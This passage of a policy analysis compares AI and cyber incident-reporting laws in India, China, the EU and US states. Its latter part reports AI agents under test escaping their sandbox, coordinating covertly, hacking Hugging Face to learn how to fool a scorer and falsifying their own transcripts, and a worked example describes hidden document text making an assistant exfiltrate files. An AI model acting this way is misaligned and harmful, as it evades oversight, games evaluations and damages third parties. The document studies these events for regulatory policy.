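CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) bind service providers, internet intermediaries, data centres, government bodies and companies of every size, including sole traders. Private individuals are exempt. Those covered must report an incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it.

The directions list 20 types of reportable incident, the last of which is attacks or suspicious activity affecting systems related to AI and machine learning. CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* gives two examples for AI, deceptive data and manipulation of a model's environment, which make the model behave wrongly. The bank with the poisoned fraud detector would therefore have a reportable type of incident. So would a developer whose unreleased model was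 stolen, because CERT-In counts the theft of trade secrets as a data breach.

CERT-In also narrowed the rule in the FAQs, which apply the six-hour limit to a listed incident only if it is a severe attack on public information infrastructure, a data breach or leak, a large-scale or very frequent incident, or a danger to human safety. A poisoned model that ranks hospital patients by urgency would meet the safety criterion, while the retailer's lost discount code would probably meet none of them. But CERT-In warns that the FAQs are not a legal document, and the directions contain no test of severity. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that a company might have to report a fake copy of its mobile app within six hours even if it had harmed nobody.

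Organisations can report by email, phone or fax. The section on the affected system in CERT-In's *Incident reporting Form* covers its web and network addresses, operating system, make or cloud details, application, location and internet provider, along with a short description of the incident. It has no separate field for a model's name, version or training data, which CISA's checklist includes. The form is optional, and an organisation can send what it knows and add the rest later, but it must keep 180 days of logs and supply them with the report.

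Failing to comply can lead to up to a year in prison, a fine or both. The Jan Vishwas Act of 2023 raised the maximum fine from 100,000 rupees to 10 million rupees (roughly $100,000). CERT-In has said it will use this power reasonably and when non-compliance is deliberate.

When an incident involves several organisations, each one that notices it has to report it, and no contract can transfer this duty or keep the incident confidential. The retailer and the developer of its shopping assistant therefore could not each leave the other to report a serious incident, although the UK's principles allow this.

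The reporting duty may also apply to an operator whose own agent broke into somebody else's server. CERT-In defines an incident as a real or suspected adverse event that results in, among other things, unauthorised access, and the definition doesn't require an attacker. CERT-In also considers that the directions apply to foreign firms. On that reading, a US developer that found its agent inside an Indian company's network would have six hours to tell CERT-In. The developer could answer that CERT-In, elsewhere in the FAQs, describes the duty as falling on organisations "affected by" an incident. The directions contain no safe harbour, so a developer has good reason to prefer the narrower reading.

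### Objections to six hours

Internet Society's *Internet impact Brief* (2022) contrasts the six-hour limit with the earlier rules, which required organisations to report as early as possible but set no number of hours. *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, describes the limit as a major shift from those more relaxed rules. In May 2022, eleven industry bodies, including the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for 72 hours instead. Trilegal's *2022 CERT-In Directions on reporting cyber incidents* also criticises the directions for not making clear what the listed incidents involve, including those affecting AI.

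The rule's vagueness is harder to excuse than its short deadline, which an operator can meet with a phone call and incomplete facts. When a model starts giving odd answers, it can take days to find out whether it is under attack or its operator installed a bad update. Because suspected incidents count, cautious operators would report every strange output while others would wait until they were sure, so CERT-In could receive many false alarms as well as late reports.

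A short deadline also does nothing about incidents that nobody notices, because CERT-In's six hours start only when a company learns of the incident. In October 2026 CERT-In said that most of the companies targeted by AI models and agents did not know their networks had been breached, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026).

An advisory of 20 November 2026, published among CERT-In's *Advisories*, suggests what the agency can and can't learn from reports. CERT-In had received reports of criminals altering business records and approval chains so that legitimate payment systems sent money to the wrong people. It warned other organisations to check the records behind a payment as well as the payment request. The advisory also describes attackers using AI agents to search for exposed systems, adapt exploits and steal credentials,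 activity that CERT-In found through its own threat hunting. This is only one advisory, but it is consistent with the October finding that victims notice missing money sooner than they notice an automated intruder.

### CERT-In's AI guidelines of 2026

CERT-In has since recommended more than its directions require. *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (June 2026) also covers software vendors and cloud providers. If a vendor learns that somebody is exploiting its product, it should immediately tell CERT-In and the affected Indian customers, and send them indicators of compromise and temporary safeguards. The guidelines mostly use "should" and "advised" and set no penalty.

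CERT-In asks for the same immediate notice for any critical or high-severity flaw, even if nobody has exploited it. Under the 2022 directions, reporting such a flaw was voluntary. The new advice is hard to reconcile with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, because a vendor can hardly tell thousands of customers about an unfixed flaw without some attackers hearing too. CERT-In responds to this problem by asking for quick fixes. It wants an emergency patch for a critical flaw in ordinary IT products that attackers could probably exploit with AI, and a patch within five days for one that a researcher has responsibly disclosed.

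CERT-In's guidelines on AI security audits, issued on 4 November 2026, state that government and private organisations must report all AI-related security incidents within six hours, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). The guidelines also say organisations should sort their AI systems into four risk levels and be able to trace training data, prompts and system changes.

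"All" would include the retailer's discount code, which the 2022 FAQs probably leave out. But Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) noted that CERT-In did not state which law the guidelines rest on, when they apply or what happens to an organisation that ignores them. Until CERT-In clarifies these points, the 2022 directions remain the safer guide to what is compulsory.

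### China's shorter deadlines

China combines an even shorter deadline with a threshold. Its incident reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025 and organise duties that already existed in its cybersecurity and data laws, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). Network operators have four hours to report and operators of critical infrastructure have one, according to Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) explains that the duty begins at incidents classed as "relatively large", such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information. Allcom's *China’s New Cybersecurity Law Demands Faster Incident Reporting From Companies* adds the example of losses above 5 million yuan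 and says a final report is due within 30 days. Such a threshold spares small companies much paperwork, but it measures only damage already done. It would exclude the retailer's discount code, even if many other assistants were open to the same attack.

### The NIS2 directive

The EU's NIS2 directive (2022) covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including health, energy, transport, cloud computing and managed IT services. It also covers some organisations of any size. Each member state puts the directive into national law, so the forms vary, and reports go to the national CSIRT or another authority the state has chosen.

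An organisation has to report a significant incident, which is one that has caused or could cause severe disruption to its services, financial loss to it, or considerable damage to other people. The word "could" makes this much broader than the UK's 2018 regulations. If somebody poisoned the model that ranks a hospital's patients, the hospital would have to report the danger to patients even if it stayed open and nobody had yet been harmed.

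The reports follow a fixed sequence:

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the organisation sends an early warning. It states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might feel the effects.
- Within 72 hours it sends a notification with a first assessment of severity and impact, and any indicators of compromise it has.
- Within a month of that notification it sends a final report on the likely cause, the damage and the remedies. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead and finishes later.

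The CSIRT should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the organisation asks. CISA makes no such promise in its playbook.

A 2024 Commission regulation adds specific tests for cloud providers and some other digital businesses. One is a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Another is the theft of trade secrets, which would cover a stolen AI model if its developer counted as a cloud provider.

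Reporting does not in itself increase an organisation's liability under NIS2, but a regulator can still act on any poor security that the notification reveals.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Duties under NIS2 depend on which organisation has the incident, while the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers products and makes their manufacturers responsible for reporting. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell "products with digital elements" (hardware or software) in the EU have had to report two kinds of event. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, defines both.

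One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as an intruder entering a software company's update server and slipping malicious code into the next release.

The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a severe incident or exploited vulnerability, and a notification within 72 hours, as under NIS2. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the final report is due within a month for a severe incident, and for an exploited vulnerability within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available.

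That last rule suits ordinary software better than AI. If no patch can remove a model's weakness, the 14 days would start when the manufacturer found a way to reduce the risk, such as cutting the model off from outside web pages. If the manufacturer never found one, the final report would never be due.

AI agents expose another gap. Suppose an agent exploits a flaw in a company's firewall without anyone telling it to attack anything. The firewall's manufacturer might argue that it has nothing to report because no "malicious actor" was involved, although the flaw is just as dangerous. The agent's developer would probably have no duty to report under the CRA either, since the security of its own product is intact.

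The table applies the two laws to some common AI systems.

| AI system | Does the maker report under the CRA? | Who might report under NIS2? |
|---|---|---|
| Document assistant that customers install on their own servers | Yes | The customer, if it is in a covered sector |
| Phone app that relies on its maker's model in the cloud | Yes, including the cloud part if the app needs it to work | The maker, if it also counts as a cloud provider |
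| Chatbot that people use only through a website | Generally no | The provider, if its service counts as cloud computing |
| AI that diagnoses patients from scans, sold as a medical device | No, because medical device law applies instead | The hospital |
| Model that a hospital builds for its own use | No, because the hospital does not sell it | The hospital |
| Free model that anyone can download | Only if the maker supplies it as part of a business | Any covered organisation that runs it |

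Open-source software stewards, such as foundations that support free software, will have their own CRA reporting duty from 11 December 2027. Many of the best-known chatbots run mainly as online services. Much of what their developers might have to report therefore depends on how national authorities interpret "cloud computing" in NIS2.

### Who sees a report, and when a CSIRT can delay it

A manufacturer files one report on a platform that ENISA runs, addressed to the CSIRT of the country where the company makes most of its decisions about product security. A company without a base in the EU chooses the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, the next option on a list that ends with the country where it has the most users. That CSIRT and ENISA receive the report at the same time. The CSIRT then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale,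 and may share some of it with the regulators who enforce the Act.

Many people therefore learn about a flaw that may have no fix. In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that dozens of government agencies would hold an up-to-date list of unpatched vulnerabilities. They feared that intruders would steal it and that governments would use it for spying.

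The final law lets the receiving CSIRT delay circulating a report on cybersecurity grounds, for no longer than strictly necessary. The manufacturer can request a delay, but the CSIRT decides. It might wait, for instance, until a company and a researcher finish a coordinated disclosure.

The manufacturer can also limit what ENISA sees, but only if it indicates in its 72-hour notification that at least one of three conditions applies: the attacker appears to have exploited the flaw only in the receiving CSIRT's country, sharing the report would harm that country's essential interests, or sharing it would create an imminent and high risk. ENISA then receives only partial information until the CSIRT releases the rest. The Commission set more detailed terms for delays in December 2025.

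This is a reasonable compromise for a prompt injection, where a full report may contain text that anyone could reuse. CSIRTs in other countries could meanwhile receive a general warning. But the experts' objection still applies to the first CSIRT, which receives the full report, and the arrangement is only as safe as the platform that carries the reports.

### The platform's first months

The platform opened on the day the duty began. Three days later, Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that it was live. Six days before the duty began, ENISA had still not published a web address for the platform, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026).

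As of mid-October, the platform worked only in English. It had no way for a company's software to submit reports, so somebody had to fill in each form by hand. A manufacturer that chooses the wrong CSIRT may have to file again. ENISA tells manufacturers that if the platform is down, they should submit when it returns, though they can contact their CSIRT directly in the meantime.

The platform wrongly calculates the 72-hour deadline as 48 hours after the early warning, instead of 72 hours after the company became aware. A company that sends its warning quickly can therefore see its next report marked overdue while it still has time left. ENISA plans to correct this. ENISA also made some sensible choices, such as letting a new user send up to 20 notifications before a CSIRT has verified that the user represents the manufacturer.

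The platform does not yet accept voluntary reports, so companies cannot use it for near misses or for flaws that nobody has exploited. Those reports would help most with AI, because they could warn other developers before an attack. Anyone who wants to report them has to contact a national CSIRT.

ENISA's FAQs don't say how many notifications manufacturers have sent, and the agency's first report on trends may not appear until 2028. Manufacturers also have less incentive to comply for now because, as ComplexDiscovery points out, the Act's fines on the face of the text apply only from 11 December 2027.

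### The proposed single entry point

An organisation in the EU may have to report the same attack to a CSIRT, a data protection authority and a financial regulator. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several laws, including NIS2, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the rules on digital resilience in finance. ENISA would run the entry point, building on the CRA platform. The Commission also proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only of breaches that pose a high risk to people.

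This would save work during an incident, but each law would keep its own test for what to report, and the proposal does not list serious incident reports under the EU AI Act. It would also put many more sensitive reports behind one login, which strengthens the security experts' warning about a tempting target. The CRA platform's early faults are a good reason to wait until it is stable before expanding its use.

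### A worked example: one flaw, a hospital and a bank

Suppose a Dutch company sells an AI assistant that reads incoming documents and drafts replies. Customers run it on their own servers. A Belgian hospital uses it for administrative letters, and a bank in Mumbai uses it for loan applications. The assistant does not diagnose anyone, so it is not a medical device and the CRA applies.

An attacker discovers that hidden text in a document can make the assistant send other files to an outside address, and uses this against both customers. At hour 0, the bank's staff notice loan files leaving their network. They phone the company at hour 2. By hour 4, the company has reproduced the attack and confirmed the flaw. At hour 5, it tells all its customers to block the assistant's outside connections, since the CRA also requires manufacturers to inform affected users. At hour 10, the hospital finds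 in its logs that patients' letters have gone to the same address. The company releases a fix on day 6.

| Latest time | Who reports | To whom | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | Bank | CERT-In and India's central bank | The affected server, the assistant's name, the outside address, a short description and logs |
| Hour 8 | Company | CERT-In | The product, the bank's discovery and the temporary safeguard |
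| Hour 28 | Company | Dutch CSIRT and ENISA, through the platform | Early warning: attackers are exploiting a flaw, and the EU countries where the product is on sale |
| Hour 34 | Hospital | Belgian CSIRT | Early warning: a suspected malicious act that may affect other countries |
| Hour 76 | Company | Dutch CSIRT and ENISA | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, what users can do, and how sensitive the information is |
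| Hour 82 | Hospital | Belgian CSIRT | First assessment of the damage, and the outside address as an indicator |
| Hour 82 | Hospital | Belgian data protection authority | Roughly how many patients and letters, the likely consequences and the remedies |
| Day 20 | Company | Dutch CSIRT and ENISA | Final report: severity, impact, anything known about the attacker, and the fix |
| One month after its notification to the CSIRT | Hospital | Belgian CSIRT | Final report: cause, damage, remedies and any effects abroad |

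The bank's two reports share a deadline because Indian financial firms report to CERT-In and the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), on aligned timetables, according to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026*. On an RBI template, a bank is asked to state separately when it told each authority.

The company's report to CERT-In is the easiest to overlook. The duty to file it rests on CERT-In's view that foreign firms are covered and that everyone who notices an incident must report it. The company's six hours to file start at hour 2, when the bank calls. The European period probably starts at hour 4, when the company has reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw. If the company sends its early warning to the platform at hour 12, the faulty counter will show the next report as due at hour 60, although the law allows until hour 76.

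The company would probably want to keep the hidden text from spreading, because other customers may not have blocked the assistant's connections. It can leave the text out of its early warning. In its 72-hour notification, it can argue that wider circulation would create an imminent and high risk, although it cannot claim that the attacker struck only in the Netherlands, since one victim is in Belgium. The Dutch CSIRT might then withhold the details until the fix is out on day 6.

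CERT-In may have had the details since hour 6, because the bank has to send logs with its report and those logs could include the document with the hidden text. A delay that the Dutch CSIRT grants does not bind CERT-In, which could publish the details in an advisory the next morning. The company would need to ask CERT-In separately to wait, and its report at hour 8 is the best place to do so.

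## The Hugging Face breach and the US state AI laws

Deadlines like those in India and the EU start only when a company learns of an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI took a week to find out. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner but could not tell whose agents they were. California already had a law on reporting AI safety incidents, and New York and Illinois had passed similar ones, but California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach to them.

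### The sequence of disclosures

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, to measure how well its models could attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. The models exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models it hosts, but it advised users to replace their access tokens. It did not know which model was behind the attack, and wrongly suggested that somebody had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely available model that had none.

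| Date (2026) | Who told whom | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement agencies | The intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public | An intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | Nothing yet: it asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face | Its own models were probably responsible |
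| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Its models' role, in a short statement |
| 28–29 July | Both companies told the public | A 23-page post-mortem from Hugging Face, and an OpenAI update that mentioned accounts on other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers told the public | A technical report and a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour |

In a technical report published in August, OpenAI explains how it connected the breach to its own research network. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the network that at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and said its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

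A server name is the kind of indicator of compromise that Anthropic's critics had wanted in 2025. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had extracted indicators from its logs but did not list any. If Hugging Face had already found the server name and sent it to other AI developers, OpenAI might have recognised it several days earlier.

### When the authorities heard

Hugging Face did not name the law enforcement agencies it told. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI said the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them when asked, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. That order of events fits OpenAI's own chronology,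 in which it linked its agents to the breach four days after Hugging Face announced that it had reported the breach to law enforcement.

It is much harder to establish when OpenAI told any authority. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* relays a spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but gives no names or dates. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had reported the matter. Rozen reported for Reuters on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed, but did not say who briefed him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to meet officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department the following week, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second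 account during model testing* (2026).

OpenAI's August account of its initial response covers its dealings with a software supplier, several outside experts and Hugging Face, but mentions no police force or government agency. Neither OpenAI's nor Hugging Face's first public statement mentions CISA. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which enforces a different reporting duty.

The public record of this incident is poor, given that OpenAI itself called it unprecedented. The public knows to the minute when the agents stole particular credentials, but not which day OpenAI first told the US government.

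### What the August reports changed

OpenAI (2026) published a short first statement on 21 July, and Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were soon demanding more detail. OpenAI's update a week later was only seven bullet points long. Fortune (2026) contrasted it with the post-mortem from Hugging Face, to which OpenAI had contributed.

OpenAI's full 37-page report disclosed that staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI told the service's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders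 handling the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

OpenAI therefore handled the flaw through ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but staff did not escalate the behaviour of the agents that found it any further within the company. OpenAI has since started work on a protocol for escalating such behaviour. The protocol will specify who decides when to notify affected parties, but OpenAI's outline does not mention notifying an authority.

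The report also undercut part of the July statement, in which OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's network six days after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect the two. OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover the attack if the agents had not been active in its network that day.

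OpenAI still left some details out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omitted the agents' prompt and contained no code, whereas Hugging Face's post-mortem included specific lines. Forlini also noted the absence of the agents' messages to one another, although OpenAI quoted several that day in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The prompt matters most, because without it outsiders can't judge how hard OpenAI had pushed the agents to succeed. OpenAI also withheld the name of one company whose service the agents had used to store files.

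### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

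About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had written in July that the agents were looking for the test's answers. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers but believed the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

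METR took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. It had much better access than outsiders usually get, but OpenAI set the limits. METR's investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warning signs in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. It also excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in a private version. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

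METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, but they stood by their conclusions. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it says almost nothing about how well OpenAI responded. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying that what OpenAI knew, and when, remained an open question.

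### Critical safety incidents in three states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets out four categories of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers set in training), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
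- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

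The category on model weights is narrow. If someone stole a developer's most capable unreleased model, the developer would not have to tell California unless somebody was hurt as a result. A developer in India would probably have to report the same theft to CERT-In within six hours. Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader, but late amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers had weakened the provision on hacking in this way. It also reported that New York's bill covered incidents with only the potential for serious harm, but New York's final law adopted California's definition, as did Illinois.

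| Law | In force from | Normal deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovering the incident | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that it occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

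*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's, and Davis Polk, a law firm, identifies the department that receives the reports. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains when the Illinois deadline starts. The governor signed that law on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, less than a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

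California and Illinois also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. SB 53 has no other emergency reporting requirement. The maximum penalty under the Illinois law is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. California's maximum is $1 million.

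California's reporting form under SB 53 has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not require the model's name, the developer's logs or a list of victims. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. SB 53 also does not require a developer to tell the company its model broke into.

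The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, but the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) reports that even lawmakers may receive redacted copies. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will write a yearly summary with anonymised totals. The summary may have to be vague, because there are so few frontier developers that readers might identify them from the details. MITRE's anonymised records protect these companies poorly for the same reason.

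Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal through which anyone may report a critical safety incident. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Large developers also send it regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California might have learned something about OpenAI's unreleased model from these summaries, but a summary of expected risks is a poor substitute for an incident report.

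### The deception category applied to the breach

The attack did not kill or injure anyone and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) test the breach against each element of that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They wrote in July, before METR's findings, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

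To be reportable, a model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so, since they had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. But Arnold and Llerena also noted that deception is hard to define for an AI agent, and that these agents might simply have used every means available. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

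METR's investigation largely settled whether the agents had used deceptive techniques. The agents researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and some learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Falsifying the record of their own actions in this way is a deceptive technique in any ordinary sense of the words. METR found such substitutions, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

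The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The better reading is that the agents' false transcripts did subvert monitoring, because staff also use transcripts to find out what an agent has done. OpenAI could argue that the agents wanted to fool a scorer, which only marks a test, but a false transcript misleads staff whatever the agent's motive. The agents also clearly subverted a control when they got past the restrictions on internet access, but they did that mostly by exploiting flaws rather than by deceit.

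The law's exception for evaluations covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. Press accounts have made it sound broader. KQED, for example, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym measures whether a model can hack a target it is given. Arnold and Llerena point out that, as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to produce an attack on a real company, so the exception arguably doesn't apply. OpenAI itself has described the agents' actions as unintended.

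Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining requirement, that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. They argue that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and that this attack fell far short of causing mass injury or $1 billion of damage.

There is also a reasonable case that the incident had to be reported. The law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and both occurred in July. The law's test is whether the incident demonstrated increased risk, not whether it came close to a catastrophe. In August, OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions no human directed. It would be awkward for the company to then maintain that the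 episode demonstrated no material increase in risk. But the law does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase, and the altered transcripts were a minor part of the attack, so a developer could still decide in good faith that it need not report.

California's officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. METR published its evidence of altered transcripts 16 days later. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to collect reports of all cyber incidents at AI companies. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the hack. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said that no breakout by an AI agent had yet clearly met the standard in the three state laws.

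### Reasons for a high threshold

A state emergency office has limited staff and focuses mainly on threats to life. Agents often cheat on tests, and OpenAI describes preventing this as a constant effort. If developers had to report every attempt by an agent to get around a restriction, one training run could produce thousands of reports, and the office might miss the important one. India's six-hour rule also risks false alarms.

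A low threshold could also discourage testing. Developers run evaluations partly to provoke bad behaviour before a model reaches customers. If each bad result created legal work and possible embarrassment, a company could avoid both by testing less. Arnold and Llerena recognise this danger and would address it by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise reports.

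Other rules already cover many ordinary break-ins, and victims usually have their own reasons to call the police, as Hugging Face did. A state AI law can therefore focus on dangers that cyber laws don't cover.

Politics also shaped SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that SB 53 had to be meaningful but also something the governor would sign. The California legislature can widen a narrow law later, and it required yearly recommendations on updating some of SB 53's definitions, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

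### Reasons for a lower one

Arnold and Llerena object that governments would hear about mass deaths or $1 billion of damage even without a reporting law. The legislature's findings in SB 53 describe timely reports as a way to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", yet three of the bill's four incident categories apply only after harm has occurred. The fourth requires a developer to judge deception and catastrophic risk before it reports, although the purpose of a report is to help the authorities make such judgements.

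The case for a high reporting threshold is also weaker because a date, a reason and a short description take little time to write, particularly for a company with lawyers and security staff. A flood of reports is a reasonable concern for failed attempts to cheat, but much less so for successful break-ins to other companies, which are rarer and easy to tell apart from routine misbehaviour.

OpenAI went public without a legal duty to do so, but this is only weak evidence that voluntary disclosure is enough. By the time OpenAI found its link to the attack, Hugging Face had announced the attack, gone to law enforcement and found an OpenAI server name in its evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its role secret. Mission Local mentions a case that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which Reuters tied the company to a hijacked German website in May. KQED asked how often models had gone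 rogue at developers that decided not to mention it, and neither California nor the federal government could answer.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, not through the reporting laws. OpenAI now wants a stronger law. Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Wiener, who defended SB 53 to KQED in July, later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

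The threshold and the deadline also affect each other. If California's law had covered any escape by agents from their developer's controls, whether or not it caused harm, the deadline would have depended on which of OpenAI's discoveries counted.

| What OpenAI's staff found | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | 29 May | 10 June |
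| 27 June: agents scanning the research network during an evaluation | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: agents with administrator control of an internal service | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: a probable link to the attack on Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

With a 72-hour deadline, a report on the 5 July discovery would have reached the state three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have allowed it to arrive a week after they had finished. The faster report would not have stopped the attack by itself. Officials would have had three days to understand a short description of a discovery whose significance the company's own leaders had not yet seen, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to halt a test.

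## The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents

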